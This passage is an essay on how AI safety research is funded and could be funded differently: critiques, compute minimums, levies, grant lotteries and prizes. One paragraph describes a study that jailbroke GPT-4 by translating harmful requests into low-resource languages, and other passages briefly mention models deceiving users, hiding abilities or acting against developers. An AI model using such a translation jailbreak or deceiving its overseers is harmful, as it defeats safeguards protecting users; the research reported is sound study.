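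Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office, made a different objection in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 essay in *Science*. They accepted that advanced AI might be dangerous, but argued that engineers alone can't make it safe, because the harm a system does depends on the people and institutions that use it. A model that does exactly what its owner wants is still dangerous if the owner is reckless or has too much power.

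The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, sees power as the main issue. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that talk of general intelligence being near helps a few large companies present their growth as inevitable and win favours from governments. On this view, a safety grant can do harm even if the research is good, because it lends credibility to the companies' story.

Alignment research is also open to criticism on its own terms. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues collected 576 papers that cited four influential ones, including the paper that introduced InstructGPT. They read the most relevant by hand and kept 94 that dealt seriously with "value alignment". Most of the 94 never defined values and relied instead on preferences, such as which of two answers a rater liked better. Many used AI models in place of human raters.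 Someone who hears that researchers are aligning AI with human values might reasonably expect them to have asked which values they mean and whose values those are. The sample stops in 2024 and favours highly cited papers, so it may miss newer work that consults people more carefully.

Smart and colleagues also give the example of the European Parliament, which uses Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives. It chose them partly because the company said its training method aligned them with human values, a claim no independent body had evaluated. Research on whether the archive tool misleads its users would be cheap and would serve the public directly, but it has little to do with catastrophe, so it would be hard to fund through many of the calls described earlier.

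### The case for spending on catastrophes

The main reply is that protection from catastrophe is a public good. Nobody can be excluded from it, and one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. Economists expect markets to supply too little of public goods, because people can enjoy them without paying.

Suppose a $1 billion research programme would reduce the chance of everyone in the United States dying by one in a million. With about 340 million people, that would save 340 lives on average. American transport officials value preventing a death at about $13 million, so the programme would be worth about $4.4 billion, or $13 a person, and would cost about $3 a person. Everyone would be better off if everyone paid, but one person's $3 would make no noticeable difference, and a company that paid the whole billion couldn't charge the people who benefited.

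Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a fuller version of this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more than governments now do, even if it counts only people alive today. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on giving enormous weight to future generations, which critics often assume the case for preventing catastrophes must do.

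The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, because nobody can measure how far a grant reduces the risk of extinction. If the true figure were one in a billion, the same programme would return less than half a cent per dollar. Present harms are easier to verify, and the public-good argument also applies to many of them. A trustworthy news environment is a public good too, and a company earns little by protecting a small minority from a biased welfare system. The public-good argument therefore shows why somebody other than companies should pay for both kinds of research, but not how to divide the money between them.

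Defenders of catastrophe funding add that voters neglect rare disasters because they lie in the future and preventing them wins no elections. The polls only partly support this. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) points out that Britain and the EU have chosen lighter regulation than they once planned, while the public wants stricter, binding rules. In the United States, majorities across the political spectrum say the government has done too little about AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. At least in polls, voters seem to want more action on AI than their governments have taken, though they may not care enough to change their vote over it.

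In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi more directly tested the claim that catastrophes distract people from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, reading about existential risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments measured only readers' opinions, so they can't rule out that ministers and foundations with limited time or staff have to choose between the two.

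### How far apart are the two fields?

Two studies suggest that safety researchers seldom work closely with ethics researchers. If they did, the choice of which field to fund would matter less.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines who writes papers with whom. It covers 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, selected using keywords and a language model from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among researchers with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same field, either safety or ethics. If two equally large groups mixed at random, the figure would be about 50%.

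The separation is real, but the headline figure probably exaggerates it. The study also reports 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, which are exactly consistent with the headline figure if every collaboration joins two safety researchers, two ethics researchers or one of each. Those categories don't include people who work on both subjects, who by the study's count made up 51% of authors with at least two papers. The calculation must have either left them out or assigned each of them to one side.

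The study also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety and ethics research, and concluded that the connection depends on a few people. But when the researchers randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from how AI research is organised in general, where a few senior people co-author many papers.

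*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. It covers 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 for how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

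| Finding | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Reject the other field's approach | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Discuss both sets of concerns side by side | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Engage with the other field and build on shared problems | 1.19% | 2.14% |

The remaining 95.4% of papers were labelled "disengaged", though most of them had no particular reason to discuss the other field. A paper testing whether an image classifier works in fog, for example, needn't discuss the philosophy of justice. The scores are also uncertain. The authors checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure isn't an independent check.

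Both studies fit the critics' claim that safety researchers pay little attention to work on present harms, but ethics researchers ignore safety work even more often. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two fields overlap considerably. Researchers in both want to understand how models reach their decisions, distrust many standard tests, and study how to teach a system what people value. A funder could pay for joint work on those problems without first deciding which kind of harm matters more.

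Neither study shows that funding for research on catastrophic risks took money from ethics research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their analysis, though they suspect it may be one of the main causes of hostility between the fields. Their acknowledgements include Schmidt Sciences, one of the 13 funders in Manifund's table. *Mind the Gap!* mentions a complaint about ethicists too, that their calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

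### What the social harms receive

Humanity AI is the largest philanthropic programme on AI's social effects. Ten American foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, announced it in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. It covers democracy, education, culture, security, and work and the economy. Spread evenly, the money comes to $100 million a year. Manifund's funders expect to give about 18 times as much to AI safety in 2026, and the more cautious estimate of $1.48 billion is still about 15 times as much.

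A fairer comparison would include other funding to address social harms. The OpenAI Foundation has a $250 million budget for jobs and the economy and gave $50 million to community groups in 2026, Anthropic has committed $200 million to AI's effects on workers, and Coefficient Giving's funding call on health and wellbeing offered up to $30 million. If all of that were spent in one year, the total including Humanity AI would be $630 million, about a third of the expected safety funding. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation would provide almost four-fifths of it, so much of the new money for studying job losses would depend on the companies whose products may cause them.

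Even this comparison leaves out what the ten foundations spend outside their joint programme, government grants on fairness and privacy, and the salaries of university researchers, who do most of the published work on bias. Some of the safety money also helps with ordinary harms. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme includes work on young people. A method that stops a model from deceiving its testers might also stop it from deceiving customers.

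Humanity AI's existence is some evidence that research on extinction risk and research on other AI harms don't compete for a fixed pot of money. Its founders didn't have to persuade Dustin Moskovitz or Jaan Tallinn to change their minds, and nothing suggests that either would have paid for research on biased hiring software if he had stopped worrying about extinction. The two kinds of research may compete more for money from newer donors. An Anthropic employee about to give away $50 million has no settled priorities and will hear mostly from advisers who specialise in catastrophic risk.

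### Who is left out

The Alignment Project's grants went to only eight countries, and AI Forge and Mercor's fund are closed to applicants from most of the world. A researcher in Nairobi or Dhaka can apply to some private funders, but these often rely on personal contacts, and she is unlikely to meet a grantmaker from San Francisco at a conference.

Geography affects what researchers find as well as who gets paid. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), three researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, but to under 1% in English. The model is old and its developer may have fixed the problem, but a team that tested only in English would have missed it. Attackers who speak only English could also exploit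 it by using a free translation tool.

Even in rich countries, some groups have little influence over AI. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of AI experts said AI designers take white adults' views into account at least somewhat well, but only 27% said the same about black adults. Pew couldn't report black or Hispanic experts' opinions separately because the sample included too few of them.

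Poorer countries do receive AI funding. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa, mainly to help people there build and use the technology. Coefficient Giving's 2026 funding call is closer to safety research because it is for work on how such countries should prepare for AI's effects. It excluded projects to develop new AI tools, according to Arizona State University. A clinic in Malawi could not have used the money to build a diagnostic chatbot, but a policy institute could have studied how African governments should respond if AI destroyed call-centre jobs, or what it would take for AI-designed medicines to reach rural patients.

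The call offered grants from under $100,000 to more than $1 million and accepted individuals and organisations from anywhere in the world. If the average grant were $500,000, the budget would cover between 20 and 60 projects. Open eligibility can favour applicants in rich countries, where research about poor countries is often done. An Oxford professor with a grants office would have found it easier to apply than a small group in Lusaka. Low- and middle-income countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, but the whole call is worth between 1% and 3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI and biosecurity in 2026.

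This comparison is a little unfair to Coefficient, which gives far larger sums to malaria prevention and other health programmes in poor countries. A child in Malawi may well gain more from a mosquito net than from a paper on AI and labour markets. If AI did cause a global catastrophe, people in Malawi would suffer too, but they would have had no part in deciding which risks to study.

### Private priorities and public subsidy

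In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich describes large foundations as an exercise of private power over public matters, with no voters who can remove their leaders and no customers who can leave. The public partly funds that power through tax relief.

Suppose an American founder gives a charity $100 million of shares that cost her almost nothing. If she had sold them, she might have owed about $24 million in federal capital gains tax. The donation avoids that tax, and under 2026 rules the deduction can save her up to another $35 million in income tax. Other taxpayers could therefore bear as much as $59 million of the cost of a gift whose purpose she alone chose. The true figure is often lower, because the law limits deductions to a share of the donor's income each year, and because she might otherwise have kept the shares until she died, in which case nobody would have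 paid the capital gains tax.

Reich himself offers one of the best defences. Because foundations answer to nobody, they can pay for slow and risky experiments that a politician facing re-election would avoid. If an experiment works, a government can take it over. Redwood Research's work on AI control followed roughly this path. But the defence works best for early, experimental spending, and is less convincing for a field that receives over a billion dollars a year, especially on subjects where governments now have their own institutes.

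Another defence is that donors disagree, so no single view of the public good prevails, which fits the funding of museums or medical research quite well but AI safety less well. One funder will supply more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2026, even if all the others keep their promises.

A third defense of these donors is that they fund things most people want. Moskovitz, like most Americans, thinks AI is advancing too quickly. That makes it harder to accuse him of overriding the public, especially when the US government is doing less than voters ask for. But the agreement is partly luck, since polls didn't lead him to fund the field and he could continue if public opinion changed. People who want AI to slow down also may not want a billionaire to choose the researchers.

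Most people don't want to settle every question by popular vote. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans would give science 57% of the attention in public debates about AI policy and the public's values 42%. Experts are better placed to judge whether a method for detecting deception works, but it is a question of values how much to spend on such methods compared with helping people who lose their jobs. Donors currently make that choice for the money they control.

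Legislatures could meet more of the public's needs themselves by attaching conditions to the tax relief they give donors, or by spending public money on research that donors neglect. Donors who pay for policy staff and lobbying have some influence over whether legislators do either.

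## How could the money be allocated differently?

Legislatures could also require AI companies to supply resources for safety research, either by setting aside some of their computing power or by paying a levy. Other proposals would change who picks the projects or when researchers get paid. Little evidence on these proposals comes from AI safety itself, so the case for each rests mostly on mathematical models and experience in other fields.

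### Minimum shares of computing

OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing went wrong partly because OpenAI could decide what the promise meant. A legal minimum would take that decision away from the company. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that leading US developers should use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The safety minimum would start at around 5% and rise if it seemed to be working. Companies could also meet it by donating computing to safety nonprofits.

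Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so a 25% minimum would have come to about $2.2 billion in six months, more than the funders in Manifund's table expected to give in the whole year. A 5% minimum would require much less. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July, which would be about 4% of all its computing if research used 70% of the total.

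A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the reserved computing, with limited exceptions. A company that used it to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of experiments they have to publish, and the research might then reveal little about their real models.

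The Human Genome Project offers a rough precedent for reserving a fixed share of funding. Its American funders set aside 3–5% of their budgets to study the project's ethical, legal and social effects. The money built up a field that had barely existed, though critics complained that the research had little influence on policy.

### Should customers or capabilities research give up the computing?

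Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares two sources of extra safety computing: the share that serves customers and the share that goes to capabilities research. Gan models a single company during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months. The company divides its computing three ways:

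research share + safety share + customer share = 1

"Research" here means capabilities research. The starting shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Three equations connect them to the danger:

- pace of progress = research model's productivity × √(research share × total computing)
- safety knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)]
- monthly danger = (danger from time + danger from progress × pace) × e^(−safety knowledge)

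Because of the square roots, halving the research share cuts the pace by 29%, and doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth. Safety knowledge reduces all later danger, and eight months of work at the starting rate of learning halves that danger.

Danger comes both from using a model, which has new chances every month to act against its developers, and from training a stronger one, which is risky however slowly the company does it. The sum of this danger over the whole period is the total hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan's regulator tries to make H as small as possible without delaying any milestone by more than 12 months or customers losing more than a set amount of service. In the main case, that limit is 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period.

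Gan's first proposition concerns safety alone. A percentage point of computing buys the same safety research whichever source it comes from. Taking it from capabilities research also slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but leaves people exposed to each generation of models for longer:

extra hazard removed by slowing research = gain from more learning time − loss from longer exposure

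In the main case, extra learning time adds 1.002 and longer exposure subtracts 0.183, for a net gain of 0.819, compared with 3.285 from the safety computing itself. A point taken from research therefore removes 25% more hazard than a point taken from customers. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, the harm from longer exposure would outweigh the benefit of extra learning time.

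The second proposition also includes customers' loss of service. The regulator should take computing from research if that removes more hazard per unit of service lost. Slowing research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the research computers that become free when the takeoff period ends. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of computing when research has 50%, safety about 15% and customers about 35%.

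| Source of the point | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Research, if freed computers can serve customers | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Research, if they can't | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

If the freed computers can answer customers' questions immediately, delay is expensive and customers should give up the computing. If a data centre built for training is poorly suited to serving customers, research should also give up some. The answer changes when customers can use 63.5% of all computing after the takeoff period.

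According to the third proposition, that threshold rises as a regulator asks customers for more, because each further cut hurts them more than the last:

√threshold = 0.478 × √c + 0.244 × h ÷ √c

Here c is the customers' share during the takeoff period, and h is the hazard removed by taking a point from research divided by the hazard removed by taking it from customers. With c at 0.352 and h at 1.25, the right-hand side is about 0.797, and squaring it gives 63.5%. As c shrinks, the last term grows. Once customers are giving up about 30% of their services, taking more from research sacrifices less than taking more from customers, even if customers could use every freed computer.

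The fourth proposition says when to do the safety research. Its formula gives the monthly growth rate of the safety share divided by the customer share:

growth rate = 2 × discount rate − growth of computing − growth of model quality − 2 × (current danger ÷ danger still to come)

With Gan's numbers, the ratio falls by at least 10% a month, so safety should get the most computing early, when knowledge can still reduce nearly all the danger. A constant safety share of about 15%, taken from customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Giving safety more than a third of all computing at first and then cutting back lowers it to 51.0%, with the same loss to customers.

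### How far to trust the numbers

The probabilities in Gan's model are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 75% starting risk comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, which said it was "highly uncertain" and gave the figure "for the sake of example". The same example gives a 40% risk under strict regulation. Gan interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is in the model. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the best customer-funded plan reduces it to about 14%.

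The comparison between customers and research is more robust, because scaling all the danger by the same factor doesn't change the 63.5% threshold. But it still depends on other guesses, including research's starting share of computing. If that share is above 64%, research should give up some computing regardless of what customers can use. If it is below 42%, customers should pay even if they couldn't use the freed computers.

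According to Anthropic's accounts, serving paying customers took at most 38% of its computing spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. If the rest, at least 62% and then at least 73%, all went to research, Gan's rule would favor research in 2026, but the result for 2025 would still depend on how much computing customers could use. The rest also includes free users and Anthropic's own use of Claude, so the research share could be below 64% in both years.

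Gan also guesses at the value of extra service to customers, assuming that it rises with the square root of quantity. If the value levels off faster, as some estimates of demand for AI services suggest, research should be the better investment in every case, but if it levels off more slowly, serving customers should be.

Gan also assumes that a month of safety research is worth the same throughout the takeoff period. The AI Futures Project thinks time is much more valuable late in the period, when more capable AI systems can help with the research, and it criticises fixed computing shares because most of the extra time they provide comes too early. In Gan's model, the advice to start early could reverse only if safety research became more than three times as productive during the period.

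The model accounts for competitors only through a 12-month limit on delays, and in most versions safety work does not advance capabilities. If safety work does advance them, a regulator who set the shares without knowing this could leave the risk 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, then checked its output. The model is most useful as a guide to what a regulator should measure, starting with how much computing goes to research and how much of it could serve customers.

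### Levies on AI companies

A levy would raise cash, which can pay salaries as well as computing bills. A 1% levy on Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 would have given an independent fund $163 million. The company could not have chosen which researchers got the money or stopped paying after a critical report. Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones asked in 2025 whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

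Britain has tried something similar with gambling. Gambling companies there used to decide how much to donate to research and treatment. Since April 2025 they have had to pay up to 1.1% of what they win from customers, and a fifth of the money goes to research through the public funder UKRI. It is too early to tell whether the research has improved.

A fund like this would still depend on the industry's fortunes, so its managers would have some reason to dislike rules that made the companies smaller. A government short of money could also spend the proceeds on something else.

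Public ownership of AI shares would create the same conflict of interest, and it might not fund research. Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposes that large companies hand over 2.5% of their value in shares each year to a national fund, which would pay adult citizens, not researchers.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary charge. A "matchmaker" would help rival AI companies share computing, data or discoveries. These deals would speed up development and leave less time for safety research, so the matchmaker would charge for the expected harm and spend the money on alignment. Economists call a charge equal to the harm imposed on others "Pigouvian", after Arthur Pigou. The formula is:

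fee = λ × e^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1) ÷ μ

λ is the speed of safety research, τ the years it has before companies release the dangerous system, and D the damage if that system is misaligned. The deal multiplies the companies' combined value by k, and μ is how fast their value grows anyway.

Suppose λ is 0.2 a year, τ is three years, k is 1.01 and μ is 0.5 a year. The deal brings the release forward by 0.04 years, or about two weeks, and lowers the chance of a safe release by 0.44 percentage points. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the fee is $4.4 billion. Two companies worth $2.5 trillion together would gain $25 billion from the deal, so they might well pay the fee.

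If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, however, the fee is $44 billion, and the companies would refuse to pay it. They might make the deal without the matchmaker. Kapelko assumes that direct deals are expensive to negotiate and that companies would not want to lose access to future matches. Even so, a voluntary fee works worst when the danger is greatest, and making it compulsory would require the government involvement that Kapelko hoped to avoid.

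### Ranking grants by their spillover

Kapelko's most useful idea for ordinary funders is to measure how much each grant advances capabilities. The measure, ρ, runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the correlations in Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing*. Kapelko treats ρ as the part of the grant that leaks into capabilities, with only 1 − ρ helping safety. A fund would reject any project above a cut-off:

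highest acceptable ρ = A ÷ (A + B)

A increases with the time left before dangerous AI and with how much safety progress each dollar buys. B increases with the amount of safety work remaining and with how much leaked money speeds up capabilities. If A and B are equal, the cut-off is 1/2. If A then halves because dangerous AI is closer than people thought, the cut-off falls to 1/3.

In this invented example, a fund can afford two of four equally expensive grants, and its cut-off is 0.5.

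| Grant | Expected safety benefit | ρ | Benefit × (1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a chatbot on human ratings | 10 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 7 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| Reducing sycophancy | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |

The measure changes the fund's choices from chatbot training and interpretability to monitoring and sycophancy, and leads it to reject chatbot training outright. Sycophancy is only narrowly ahead of interpretability for second place. If interpretability's ρ were 0.35, its adjusted benefit would be 5.2 and it would replace sycophancy.

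Kapelko models a fund for safety research in which some of the money leaks into capabilities. The paper proves that when leakage is above a cut-off, a bigger fund cannot make safety research outpace capabilities, because the leaked money speeds them up too much. In a stricter version of the model, any leakage eventually has the same effect. If the model is right, funders should consider what they pay for before they try to raise more.

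An 80% correlation between a safety test and capability doesn't mean that 80% of a grant for work on that test makes models more capable. Some correlations, such as the one for sycophancy, are negative and so fall outside a scale from 0 to 1, and research on liability law has no test score to correlate. The stricter standard in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* would give a better estimate, but it still wouldn't count the work of capabilities researchers who build on a safety paper.

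### Lotteries above a quality bar

Funders could choose among good proposals by lottery, since reviewers can often spot a bad proposal but have trouble ranking the good ones. Reviewers would check which proposals pass a minimum standard, and the funder would draw the winners from those at random. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand have used this method. A lottery would save reviewers' time and give applicants who pass the same chance whether or not they know any grantmakers.

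Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, collects evidence of how much luck already affects science funding. One Australian study simulated how 2,705 applications, 620 of them funded, would have fared with different reviewers. Only 9% of the applications were funded in every simulation, and 59% of those originally funded would sometimes have been rejected. In the United States, stimulus money let a health institute fund 165 projects that had scored too low, alongside 458 that had met its usual standard. The two groups did not clearly differ in citations per dollar.

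Early results from lotteries are encouraging but limited. The British Academy reported "greater diversity of awardees and institutions" after the first year of its lottery (cited in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, 2024). *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a study linking a German scheme that drew lots before peer review to more women taking part and lower estimated costs. More varied winners may do better research, but neither finding shows that they did. Applicants to New Zealand's scheme favoured the lottery by roughly two to one.

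Wang's own study gives a reason to take reviewers' scores into account. Wang took 10,625 papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024, and asked which ones it should have accepted if it had had 10% more places. Judged by later citations, the papers with the highest average scores did better than papers picked at random. Papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did performed about as well as the random picks, and trailed the highest-scoring papers by 7.75 percentile points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09).

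This raises doubts about the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process, which deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. But papers differ from grant proposals, Wang could verify later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and a safety project can succeed without being cited. Evaluators with a limited budget to spend may also think harder than reviewers assigning scores.

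A simple lottery can reject a proposal that every reviewer preferred and fund one that barely passed. Funders can largely avoid this by accepting the clear winners and drawing lots only among proposals whose scores are too close to rank, as researchers have proposed for the Swiss National Science Foundation. This method would suit a round like the first one at grantmaking.ai, where reviewers endorsed far more applications than the organisers could fund, but not a $160 million grant to start a new laboratory, which may have only one serious candidate.

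### Citizens' panels

Funders can also use a lottery to choose who allocates the money. A funder could pay 100 randomly selected citizens to question experts over several weekends and then divide a budget between broad purposes, such as controlling rogue AI systems, protecting chatbot users and preparing for job losses. Specialists would pick the projects for each purpose. This would address the complaint that a few donors decide how much catastrophic risks matter compared with everything else.

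The best evidence comes from Brazil, where many cities let residents debate and vote on part of the city budget. *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil* (Sónia Gonçalves, 2014) compares cities with and without this system between 1990 and 2004. Cities that used it spent a larger share of their budgets on sanitation and health, which residents had asked for, and fewer infants died. Cities chose whether to adopt the system, so those that did may have differed from the others in other ways too.

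A panel can't see for itself whether an AI model is hiding its abilities, as residents can see whether their street has a sewer. It would depend on the experts it heard from, and whoever chose those experts would have a lot of influence. Private donors could also ignore a panel they disagreed with, so panels would make most sense for public money or the proceeds of a levy, where a legislature could make the panel's decisions binding.

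### Payment after results

The Corrigibility Research Fund's retroactive prizes are a small example of payment for results. In the best-known large example, donors committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, payable only if companies delivered suitable ones. In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report that three vaccines qualified and more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since companies were already developing such vaccines for rich countries.

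Donors who offer to pay for a new vaccine can specify in advance what it must do. Nobody can yet do that for an aligned superintelligence, and a prize for a high score on a published test would reward people for training models to pass the test. Prizes for narrower goals are more practical. For example, judges could secretly train some models to deceive their users, mix them with normal ones, and pay the first team whose method reliably told them apart.

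Prizes favour people with savings and punish failure. According to Wang, the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional research comes from a scheme that tolerated failure over many years. A funder could reduce both problems by paying basic salaries from the start and keeping the prize as a bonus, but it would then have to choose whom to back before seeing any results.
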